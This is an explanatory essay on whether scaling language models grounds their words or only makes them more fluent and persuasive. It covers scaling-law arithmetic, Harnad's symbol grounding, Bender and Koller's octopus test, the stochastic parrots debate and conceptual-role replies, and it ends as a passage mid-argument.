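# Does scaling language models ground their words, or only make them more convincing?

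## What grounding, fluency and scale mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on text to produce text. The number of parameters, the adjustable values on which a model's behaviour depends, has grown from 1.5 billion in OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to 2.8 trillion in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (2026). Over the same years, the output of such models became more fluent and far more useful. Some researchers think that larger models connect words more closely to things and to a conversation partner's meaning, while others think that larger models mostly write more convincing text. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but much of it is about terms, because "grounding" has at least two established meanings and "scale" often stands for everything that changed between one product and the next.

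Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "I like to eat", for example, "bread" should get a much higher probability than "rocks". The training program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.61. The average penalty over a body of text is called the loss. It measures how well the model predicts text, without checking the text against the things it describes. To write, the trained model picks a token according to its probabilities,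 adds it to the text and repeats the step.

### Two meanings of "grounding"

Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that researchers who build language technology use "grounding" for almost any link from text to data or images. In cognitive science, the word means the process by which two people establish the shared information they need to communicate. A claim that a model is "better grounded" can therefore mean two different things, so it helps to give them separate names.

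Referential grounding is the connection between a system's words or internal states and the things they are about. Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) gave the standard illustration of a lack of grounding. Someone tries to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. The learner looks up one string of characters, finds another, looks that up too, and never arrives at what anything means. Harnad thought this task difficult but possible for an adult who already speaks another language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something close to it by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. He thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese this way as a first language, whose position resembles that of a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape. People can interpret the program's output, as they can interpret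 a book, but the meaning then comes from their own heads.

Harnad's proposed remedy starts from the senses. A system would first form analog copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on a retina, and could use these to judge how alike two views are. It would then learn to detect the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with them, and the name "horse" would attach to the output of that detector. Once some names are grounded this way, the system can learn others from descriptions. For example, if it can pick out horses and stripes, it can learn "zebra" by being told that a zebra looks like a striped horse.

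It is unclear how far this argument applies to language models. Harnad aimed it at programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, and saw neural networks as a different kind of system and a natural candidate for learning the feature detectors. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper that distinguishes five kinds of grounding, also stresses how narrow the original target was. Still, a network that has received only text resembles the dictionary learner in that it has no sensors. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, but admits surprise at how much it can do without it, and suspects that language itself, at very large scale, supplies constraints that help.

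In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe communicative grounding as the way partners in a conversation work together to add to their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share and take each other to share. For an utterance to add to common ground, one person must present it and the other must accept it by giving evidence of having understood. Both must believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand.

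In one of Clark and Brennan's recorded examples, Alan asks Barbara, stumbling a little, whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says "no". On their reading, Barbara heard the last phrase correctly but did not understand it, so she starts a repair, a short exchange in which the partners fix a problem of hearing or understanding. Alan's "yeah" completes the repair. Her "no" then answers the question and, because it is the right sort of reply, shows Alan that she understood it.

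People want positive evidence of this kind and do not assume success just because nobody complains. A nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a relevant next turn is enough. They also share the work: a speaker will often offer a rough description and let the partner help finish it, because this takes the pair less effort than it would take the speaker to compose a perfect one alone. A reply in good English can still show a misunderstanding. Clark and Brennan quote an exchange in which Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him.

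Either kind of grounding can be present without the other. In another of their examples, Alan says "my dogs" and means his feet. However firmly a listener connects the word "dog" to dogs, they must still work out with Alan what he is talking about. That depends on his communicative intent, which is what he wants to achieve by speaking. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller include this intent in their definition of meaning. Conversely, two flatmates can fully agree on what they mean by "the mouse in the kitchen" when the kitchen has no mouse. Evidence that a model's internal states match the layout of the world therefore gives us little indication of whether the model would notice that it had misunderstood Alan.

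### Fluency, persuasiveness and accuracy

Fluency is how natural, coherent and well-formed a text is, whether or not it is true. It belongs to form, the observable side of language. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate texts, or estimate it with perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is low when a language model assigns high probability to the text. Persuasiveness is how far a text moves its readers' beliefs, and measuring it takes an experiment with a control group that did not read the text or talk with the model. Accuracy is agreement with the facts, so measuring it takes a reference outside the text, such as an answer key or an encyclopedia.

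A model can write more fluently than another yet be less factually accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared models fine-tuned with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training record can influence the result, with models fine-tuned without it. The private models often wrote text with lower perplexity, but the others scored higher on FactScore, the share of a text's individual claims that a reference source supports. Lower perplexity also did not predict factual accuracy across individual texts. Because this kind of fine-tuning is unusual, the results do not show how often fluency and accuracy diverge in ordinary models.

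Accuracy includes both giving correct answers and avoiding false ones. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across many fields, found that larger models with public weights answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a false answer, instead of declining to answer, when it lacks the correct one.

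Accuracy is also different from grounding. A printed encyclopedia is very accurate, but Harnad uses the symbols in a book as his example of symbols whose meaning comes from the reader. A speaker whose words are well grounded can still lie. High accuracy is evidence of some connection to the world, but how strong that evidence is depends on how else the right answers could have been produced.

Scaling can make the same language model both better grounded and more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversational models become more persuasive with scale, and *AA-Omniscience* found that factual accuracy increases with size. The remaining question is how much scaling increases grounding and persuasiveness, and why.

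### Scale and the scaling law

Scale covers the number of parameters, N, the amount of training data, D, which researchers count in tokens, and the computation that training takes. For a standard model the computation comes to about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so N and D largely fix it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters and between 5 and 500 billion tokens, and described their losses with one formula:

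L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

Hoffmann's group also used its results to design a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, and the formula usually goes by that name. The published numbers were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a plot, and found that the formula with its published numbers did not fit them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded its values too coarsely. One symptom was that the formula recommended about 70 training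 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann's group had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected version recommends about 20:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

That ratio has since held up. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, using three counts of the models' parameters that differ by up to 15.2 percent, and got roughly 20 each time.

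Now take two models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 10 billion, and train both on 200 billion tokens. For the smaller one, N^0.3478 is about 1,350, and 482.01 divided by 1,350 is 0.36. For the larger one N^0.3478 is about 3,006, and the term drops to 0.16. The data term is the same for both: D^0.3658 is about 13,600, which gives 0.15. The predicted losses are

1 billion parameters: 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.15 = 2.33

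10 billion parameters: 1.82 + 0.16 + 0.15 = 2.13

Increasing the parameters tenfold lowers the loss by 0.20. The geometric average of the probability the model gives to the true next token rises from just under 10 percent to just under 12 percent. A further tenfold increase would lower the loss by less, because each one divides the size term by about 2.2 and leaves the other terms unchanged. Hoffmann's original values, without the rounding, give losses of 2.30 and 2.11 for the same two models, so the correction barely changes the predicted benefit of size in this range. It mainly changes the floor and the data term.

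The formula is much less reliable far outside the range of the data. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched for curves that fit each set at least as well as the one the standard method returns. When extended to 300 times the largest training computation in the data, these curves differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation they implied for reaching a given loss.

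### What a lower loss leaves open

The drop of 0.20 is an average over every token in the test text, including commas, so a model could achieve it by learning either style or facts. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the total loss falls by 20. Every token might have become 22 percent more probable, as could happen if the model had picked up the author's style. Or five tokens, such as names and dates, might have gone from a probability of 1 percent to 55 percent while the other 95 stayed the same, because the model had learned those facts.

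Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens through more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a given token typically stays level, drops over a short stretch of training and levels off again. The smooth curve of average loss combines many such drops at different times. The drops come early for frequent tokens and general prose, and late for rare tokens, code, explicit reasoning and tokens that depend on a long stretch of earlier text. The same pattern of separate drops appears as model size increases, rather than training time. This gives some reason to think that later gains consist less of surface habits. But the study sorted tokens by frequency, source and length of context, and these don't distinguish facts from phrasing, since a rare surname in a stock phrase also counts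 as a rare token.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested factual knowledge directly by measuring how well models recall scholarly references. It found that recall follows an S-shaped curve in a combination of the logarithm of the parameter count and how well the training data cover the topic. Across 16 models from four families, the curve accounted for about 60 percent of the variation. Larger models recalled more, mainly on more obscure topics, so adding parameters does improve factual recall, at least of this kind. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that in Pythia, a suite of open models in several sizes, models with the same loss got about the same scores on a range of tasks whatever their size, so loss is a good guide to performance within one such family.

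Loss can be an unreliable guide to accuracy. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that when researchers continued to pretrain three finished models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, factual accuracy rose at first and then often fell back, while the loss kept improving. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved for a broad class of models that if a model predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that the same model gets wrong. The proof does not establish that users will often encounter such sequences.

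### After pretraining

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into a model that answers. Developers usually train it first on example dialogues. The next step is preference optimization, in which people compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Developers also train recent models on tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum with a known answer or a program that has to pass tests. These checks don't depend on the preferences of raters, who may choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one.

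Developers can also add image input and tool use without making the language model itself larger. For image input, an encoder network converts a picture into lists of numbers in the same format as those that represent tokens, and the model processes both together. For tool use, a separate program checks the model's output for requests in a fixed format, runs the web search or code, and inserts the result into the model's input. The dictionary learner had neither. Images come closest to the sensory input that Harnad asked for, although the model would still have to learn from them to tell horses from mules.

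### Comparing sizes and comparing generations

Suppose a company's new chatbot answers more factual questions than the old one. The company may have changed the number of parameters, the training text, the post-training and the tools, and it may have published none of this. Nobody outside the company can then say how much of the improvement came from scale. OpenAI never disclosed the parameter count of GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had to use estimates of scale from the research organization Epoch AI. Loss does not provide a common measure across generations either. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) points out that the two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models, were trained on different text, so their pretraining losses are not comparable.

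To isolate the effect of scale, researchers train models of several sizes on the same text with the same recipe. Wang and colleagues did this with 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, training each on 10 billion tokens. They tuned the training settings for each size, which is normal because settings that suit a small model can hold back a large one. Tests of conversation must also control for post-training, which shapes how a model talks. In the persuasion study, researchers gave one group of models identical chat training and fitted the trend for that group separately from the trend for models with their developers' own post-training. Differences in post-training therefore can't explain the results within the first group, though any differences in pretraining data still could.

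The precaution matters because the recipe can outweigh size. In *AA-Omniscience*, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, with 9 billion parameters, beat models of comparable or larger size on an overall index of reliability. Clean tests are limited because researchers can seldom afford to train a series of very large models. Series like the one Wang and colleagues trained stop at a few billion parameters, so applying their results to models with trillions is an extrapolation.

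## The view that more text improves form but not meaning

In a well-known argument, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) claims that a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) On this view, more text and more parameters improve a model's command of form but bring it no closer to what the words mean. If the argument is sound, experiments with larger models are unnecessary.

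The dispute began with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a reply to the paper. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam’s Razor and Bender and Koller’s Octopus*, describes teaching the dispute to undergraduates and recommends that they also work through the natural counter-arguments.

### Meaning as a relation

For Bender and Koller, form includes marks on a page, bytes in a file and movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning links form to something outside language. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents that people can have. E × I is then the set of all possible pairs of one expression and one intent, and meaning is a selection from those pairs:

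M ⊆ E × I

A pair (e, i) belongs to M if someone can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent of getting a listener to open a particular window. To understand e is to retrieve i from it. The intent always concerns something outside language, though not necessarily something physical. People also talk about bank accounts, file systems and situations they have made up.

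People can use the same expression with different intents, so Bender and Koller add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression e with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant across uses. A speaker with intent i chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits the situation. The listener recovers s from e, then combines it with knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind to work out i. In one of their examples, a person says that a photographer asked them "to do a Napoleon". The conventional meaning refers only to the French emperor, so the listener has to work out that the photographer wanted a pose with one hand inside the coat.

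Bender and Koller do not commit to a theory of conventional meaning (s). They require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of checking whether a sentence is true in a model of the world. C, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings, therefore connects language to something outside it, as M does, and requires referential grounding. Inferring the speaker's intent (i) from s also requires common ground. Bender and Koller claim that a language model trained only on form learns neither C nor M, so their claim covers both kinds of grounding.

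### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands and send each other messages by telegraph through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and good at spotting statistical patterns, but it knows no English and cannot see either island. In time it learns to predict very accurately how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself, pretending to be B.

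At first, A and the octopus exchange small talk about their days. Bender and Koller think the octopus could manage this, since such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what B would improve. The octopus has no idea what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. It may have noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B tended to answer such messages with "Cool idea, great job!" It sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, but she has supplied the meaning herself, because she assumes that anyone who writes to her in English wants to tell her something.

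Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Answering her now requires mapping words accurately to things, as well as reasoning and invention, and here Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail.

The bear example supports a prediction about behaviour, that a system trained only on form will eventually give useless replies. The catapult example supports a claim about how to interpret behaviour, since a satisfying reply may owe its sense entirely to the reader. The philosopher John Searle needed only the second kind of claim for his Chinese Room (1980), in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules in books to answer Chinese questions as well as a native speaker would. Bender and Koller also predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, so their view can be checked against evidence in a way that Searle's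 cannot.

### Java, photographs and children

Two more thought experiments involve no invention or danger and concern only the link between expressions and their meanings. In the first, suppose a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but has no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs. Someone then asks the model to run a program and give the result.

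In the other case, a model learns from English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping, or says that Kim called a dog in the picture cute and asks it to mark the part of the picture that Kim meant. Bender and Koller admit that both tests look absurdly unfair, but their point is that the tests are unfair because the training data lacks what the model would need to pass them.

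Proponents of this view also appeal to how children learn language. Dutch children who choose to watch German television do not pick up German. Infants in English-speaking homes learn to tell Mandarin sounds apart after short sessions with a live speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learn a new label from a person looking at the same object as them, but not from someone behind a screen.

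These findings show what children need, but a machine that reads far more text than any child hears might not need all of it. And if the television cases showed that machines can't learn meaning from text, they would also show that machines can't learn it from speech paired with pictures. Bender and Koller say elsewhere that such pairing could let a machine learn some meaning.

A related dispute concerns people who are both deaf and blind. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google drew on Helen Keller's writings to argue that no single sense is necessary for forming concepts. In a 2026 lecture, Bender replied that the comparison with language models dehumanizes Deafblind people and that nobody has shown models to have inner lives or relationships as people do. Keller's case gives little support to either extreme. She learned the word "water" without sight or hearing, but she relied on touch,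 feeling water from a pump run over one hand while her teacher spelled the word into the other.

### Is the training data form alone?

Without the stories, the argument runs as follows:

- Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
- A language model's training data contain expressions only.
- Nobody can learn a relation from data that show just one side of it.
- So a language model cannot learn meaning, and more data of the same kind will not help.

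Bender and Koller limit their claim to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict strings. They write that a system trained on text paired with other data could learn meaning to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They give the examples of text paired with photographs, and dialogues annotated to show whether communication succeeded, for instance by recording where the listener looked.

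They are undecided about whether labelled data provides more than form. For example, a dataset may mark one sentence as following from another. One could say that a model trained on it learns to find instances of this relation without understanding the text, or that the label is already a signal beyond form.

In response to critics, Bender and Koller concede that Java code on GitHub can provide partial grounding when it includes unit tests, short pieces of code that state what a program should return for a given input. But they add the condition that the developer must equip the learner to identify and interpret the tests. This condition is hard to justify. Suppose a file defines a function `twice`, which adds a number to itself, and later contains the line `assertThat(twice(7)).isEqualTo(14)`. A model learning to predict this text is penalized if it gives "14" a low probability. It can guess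 from the numbers that are common in such lines, but the reliable way to keep the penalty low over thousands of files is to work out what the function does to 7, which the model can do without being told that the line is a test.

This example applies only partly to English. A program's outputs are data, so a text file can contain them. Text can only describe an intention to have a window opened, and the description is another expression. Under Bender and Koller's definition, a model could therefore learn some of the meaning of Java from files on GitHub, but whether it could do the same for English remains open. Later researchers have tried to settle this question with proofs for simplified languages.

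Few chatbots in use today fit the definition, because most have also learned from captioned images, programs checked by tests, and people's ratings. Bender and Koller accept captioned images and test results as partial grounding. Ratings resemble their example of dialogues annotated for success, but are a weaker signal because the rater is often not the person who asked. The argument still applies to pretraining on plain text, which accounts for much of what a model learns, but it cannot show that a finished chatbot has learned no meaning.

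### Can one side of a relation reveal the other?

Even in plain text, one side of a relation can teach something about the other, and Bender and Koller don't quite deny this. They describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents, and say that what the octopus learns reflects both those intents and the meaning relation. They also grant that BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has probably learned something about meaning. They call what it learned a useful but incomplete reflection of meaning, comparable to what grammar or similarity between words captures.

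But a reflection of meaning can be more or less complete. If a model picks up a faint one from a little text, it might pick up a much fuller one from far more, in which case size would matter. The argument does support a limit on what more text can teach. The octopus might learn every pattern that connects "coconut" with "rope", "palm" and "milk", and still be unable to pick out the coconut from a row of objects. More messages of the same sort would not obviously change that.

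Bender and Koller had a further reason to doubt that high scores meant understanding. In one experiment they cite, BERT did surprisingly well at choosing the unstated assumption that completes an argument. The experimenters then added altered copies of the test items, each with one piece negated, so that words that had hinted at the right answer now appeared equally often with the wrong one, and BERT's accuracy fell to chance. In another experiment, on whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had been relying on overlap between the two sentences. Its score dropped well below chance on items designed to defeat that shortcut. These results show that a good score can rest on surface cues, but they cover only one early model and two tests, so they are weak evidence of how often later models do the same.

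### "There is so much form out there"

Real models read trillions of words, whereas the octopus overhears two people, but Bender and Koller argue that this difference in quantity doesn't matter. The octopus can listen for as long as it likes, and their other thought experiments also allow unlimited Java and English.

They then consider whether enough text might at least let the octopus keep giving convincing answers. They think it would not, because people constantly form new intents about changing circumstances, so the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of message and reply. They write that such memorization might score well on a test where nobody expects perfection, but probably would not lead to human-like understanding.

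But a model could also handle endless cases by learning a procedure instead of memorizing pairs. There are about 8 × 10^19 ways to add one ten-digit number to another. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, holds about 4.5 × 10^13 bits, less than one bit for every million of those sums, so it could not store all the answers. A schoolchild can work out any of them with a procedure that fits on half a page. If predicting text leads a model to such a procedure, new cases are no longer an obstacle, at least where a procedure exists. Bender and Koller's octopus already does a little of this when it treats words from similar contexts as interchangeable.

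A compact procedure does not amount to meaning in their sense, since a pocket calculator has one and intends nothing by its answers. But it does mean that an octopus with only form need not eventually be caught out. Their reply still holds only for news. The octopus cannot learn from old messages that a tree fell on A's hut this morning, but B would not know either until A sent word.

### The bear, then and now

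Bender and Koller tried the plea on a real model, the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. They wrote an opening in which a man called Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and that he only has some sticks, and a survivalist begins to explain what to do. They printed the first five continuations without picking the best. One advised Robinson to punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait there, and then give the bear all the sticks. Another told him to place the sticks over his head, after which his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks. Asked to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation went off topic. Bender and Koller suggested that no pure language model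 could do such sums.

Given Robinson's plea, a current chatbot will typically offer ordinary, usable advice, telling him not to run, to back away slowly while facing the bear, and to hold the sticks above his head to look bigger. It will often add that the right response to an attack depends on the kind of bear.

The change counts against the prediction that the bear would expose a system like the octopus. Bender and Koller could reply that the web is full of advice about bears, so a model can give a good answer without linking the word "bear" to any animal. This is plausible, but it contradicts their claim that the emergency requires an accurate mapping from words to things. They could also reply that today's chatbots are no longer like the octopus, because they have learned from images, ratings and checked tasks as well as from text. This is a fair defence of the prediction about the bear,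 but not of the remark about arithmetic, because base models, which have only learned to predict text, can add three and five.

The claim about interpretation still holds, because good advice about bears does not show that the system could recognize a bear or that it wanted A to live. Every answer sent over a telegraph line is more text, and a test made only of text cannot directly show a link between text and anything else. The photograph test avoids this problem because the right answer may be a region of a picture. Models trained on images paired with text can now pass tests of that kind, but this is consistent with what Bender and Koller said about paired data, so it is not evidence against their claim.

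It is harder to say what result from a text-only model would count against this view. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. If these became as accurate as systems trained on translations, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who responds this way to every success no longer predicts how models will behave and only makes a claim about how to interpret their behaviour. The Java test is less open to this response, because Bender and Koller count running a program correctly as part of knowing the language. Current models can follow a good deal of code, but they learned from code that included tests, comments and worked examples, so they have not taken the test as Bender and Koller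 set it.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the argument to criticize the race to build larger models. Their table of recent models runs from BERT, with 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of text, to Google's Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion parameters and 745 gigabytes, or about 4,600 times the parameters and 47 times the text. They argued that such models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating form.

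Proponents of this view did not deny that the text was getting better. Older models predicted each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer, so they could capture only local patterns. Newer models take in much longer stretches of text and stay on topic for paragraphs. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* gives the example of a detailed biography of a Russian mercenary leader that OpenAI's GPT-3 produced after a few short questions and answers. The paper calls such text "seemingly coherent" because readers make sense of language by imagining who wrote it, what that person believes and what they want to convey. Readers do this even when a machine produced the text.

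In its best-known passage, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a language model's text has any grounding in an intention to communicate, in a model of the world or in a model of what the reader is thinking. The paper says that such grounding is impossible because nothing in the training involved sharing thoughts with a listener, which the machine is also unable to do. The paper therefore describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. It calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

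"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a language model's text is grounded in any model of the world, which goes further than Bender and Koller had a year earlier. They had argued that a model's internal states fall short of meaning, but allowed that these capture some aspects of it. Nobody can tell whether a network has built up internal states that match the layout of a city or a board game just by noting that it was trained on text. The paper's word "haphazardly" is also hard to reconcile with outputs such as correct sums of numbers that the model has never seen together. The paper does cite evidence that larger models are easier to prompt into revealing personal details from their training data, so some output is repetition, but this evidence doesn't establish whether the rest is.

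Their warning about fluency is stronger, since it depends less on what happens inside the model. They cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook greeting, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Someone who cannot read the original has only the translation to judge by, and a fluent one gives no hint that anything is wrong. They expect large models to make this worse, because errors in a longer passage are harder to notice when the surrounding text is coherent. This implies that larger models become more convincing without becoming more meaningful, and that readers lose some of the clues they once used to catch mistakes.

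### The argument in 2026

In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) applies the same analysis to the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. She writes that they are more complex than earlier programs but, at a fundamental level, also only manipulate linguistic form. She compares them to ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as swapping pronouns and adding a stock phrase to turn "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum expected that nobody who saw the rules would credit the program with understanding. But his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it, and some psychologists hoped to use it to widen access to therapy. Bender adds that a chat window and the word "I" strengthen the illusion of understanding.

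ELIZA is excellent evidence that people will feel understood when nothing understands them. That makes the feeling a poor guide, but it doesn't show that the feeling is always mistaken. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, points out that the claim that language models lack the internal operations that make up reasoning must be judged separately. Bender hypothesizes that what testers call reasoning may be their own interpretation of a system that models how word forms are distributed in text and repeatedly outputs likely next words. Studies of what models compute internally can support or undermine this hypothesis.

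Bender's article makes a broader claim than the 2020 paper did. Bender and Koller limited their argument to systems trained only to predict strings, but the models she now names have had other training too. She mentions human ratings as an example of the poorly paid labour behind AI products. If a model also learns something from those ratings about what people want from an answer, then by the earlier paper's standard the ratings supply a little of what string prediction lacks. Bender would need a new argument to rule this out.

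Her co-author Margaret Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper "Shmargaret Shmitchell", narrowed the phrase instead. In *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* (March 2026), Mitchell applies it only to language models, not to the wider systems that companies build on them, which include search tools and other software. If a chatbot looks up a fact on the web, that shows what the wider system can do, and the language model inside it may still be a stochastic parrot. But post-training changes the parameters of the language model itself, so its effects do bear on whether the model is a parrot. Bender published her own clarification the same year, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*.

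*🎯🦜*, a sentence-by-sentence reading by the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026), examines what the 2021 passage still covers. Salvaggio imagines a model that can check a live timetable to see whether a train has left. This makes the model more useful, but in Salvaggio's view it changes little about meaning, because the news of the train reaches the model as more text. However, a person who reads the departure board in another city also learns about the train from text, and nobody concludes that the person's words are no longer connected to trains. The person has also encountered trains in other ways, so the case depends on how the reader learned the word "train" rather than on the timetable.

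In another essay, *On Flocks*, Salvaggio drops the parrot metaphor for systems in which many agents work together and proposes "stochastic flocks" instead. Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, oppose any such retreat. They object both to critics who use the parrot merely to counter hype and to those who soften the critique as models improve. They are concerned with what kind of working goes on in these systems and who bears the burden of it, which better performance does not settle.

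Of the three denials in the 2021 passage, Salvaggio finds the one about the reader's state of mind hardest to accept. An industry has adjusted language models to suit an imagined reader, using human ratings among other methods, though a model may not imagine anyone as it produces a sentence.

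## The view that text already carries meaning and reference

Bender and Koller treat text as form alone, so they argue that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. In a 2022 survey of researchers in the field, about half of those who answered agreed that such a model could understand language in a non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Two different views hold that text offers more than form. On the conceptual role view, a word's meaning lies largely in how its concept relates to other concepts. Text is full of evidence about these relations, so scaling should help a model capture more of them, and therefore more meaning. On the externalist view, a word refers to something because of how a community has used it. A model that learns to use the community's words may therefore also acquire their reference, regardless of the model's size.

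### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume without showing that reference is the key to meaning. Words such as "justice" and "wit" have no obvious referent. A perpetual motion machine cannot exist, yet people understand the phrase. San Francisco has no king, but people can work out that if it had one, he would live in the Presidio. These examples weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than they seem to, because Bender and Koller never required intents to concern physical things.

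The example of a postage stamp is harder to answer. A country could make its stamps of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities in advance, so a stock of known referents cannot settle whether something is a stamp. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and changes when they do. For example, once credit cards existed, everyone knew that you could buy stamps with them.

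The physics equation f = m × a likewise states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them. Most people can't say what a force ultimately is, but they can work out from the equation that giving twice the mass the same acceleration takes twice the force. On the conceptual role view, someone who can do this already knows part of what "force" means.

If this is right, one can tell what a model means by a word only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its training data or design alone. Meaning also comes in degrees. The word "water" had meaning before people knew that water is H₂O, and the discovery enriched their concept of it. Piantadosi and Hill think Bender and Koller's octopus similarly has some parts of the concept of a coconut but lacks others, such as what one looks like. They treat reference as an optional part of a concept's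 role that matters for only some words.

Harnad's dictionary learner would also have a web of relations, but Harnad argued that these relations only lead from words to other words, never to the things the words refer to. On the conceptual role view, the learner still knows something, because it knows how the entries relate to each other. But this view is partly a decision about what to call "meaning", and it doesn't settle whether the learner could find a horse.

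### The prediction argument

Piantadosi and Hill argue that predicting text could teach a model about concepts because human concepts produced the text. Astronomers can build a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced those movements, and a learner might likewise work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. Piantadosi and Hill also cite a 1980 physics result showing that a series of single measurements is sometimes enough to reconstruct the geometry of a system that varies in several dimensions. Text is only a partial record of thought, but it can likewise contain more information than it appears to. They offer this as a warning against trusting intuition about what a learner can deduce, and it supports only that warning.

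Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar argument using a detective novel. On the last page, the detective names the murderer. Sutskever argues that a model must follow the plot, weigh the clues and work out who did it to predict that name well, so getting better at prediction means understanding more.

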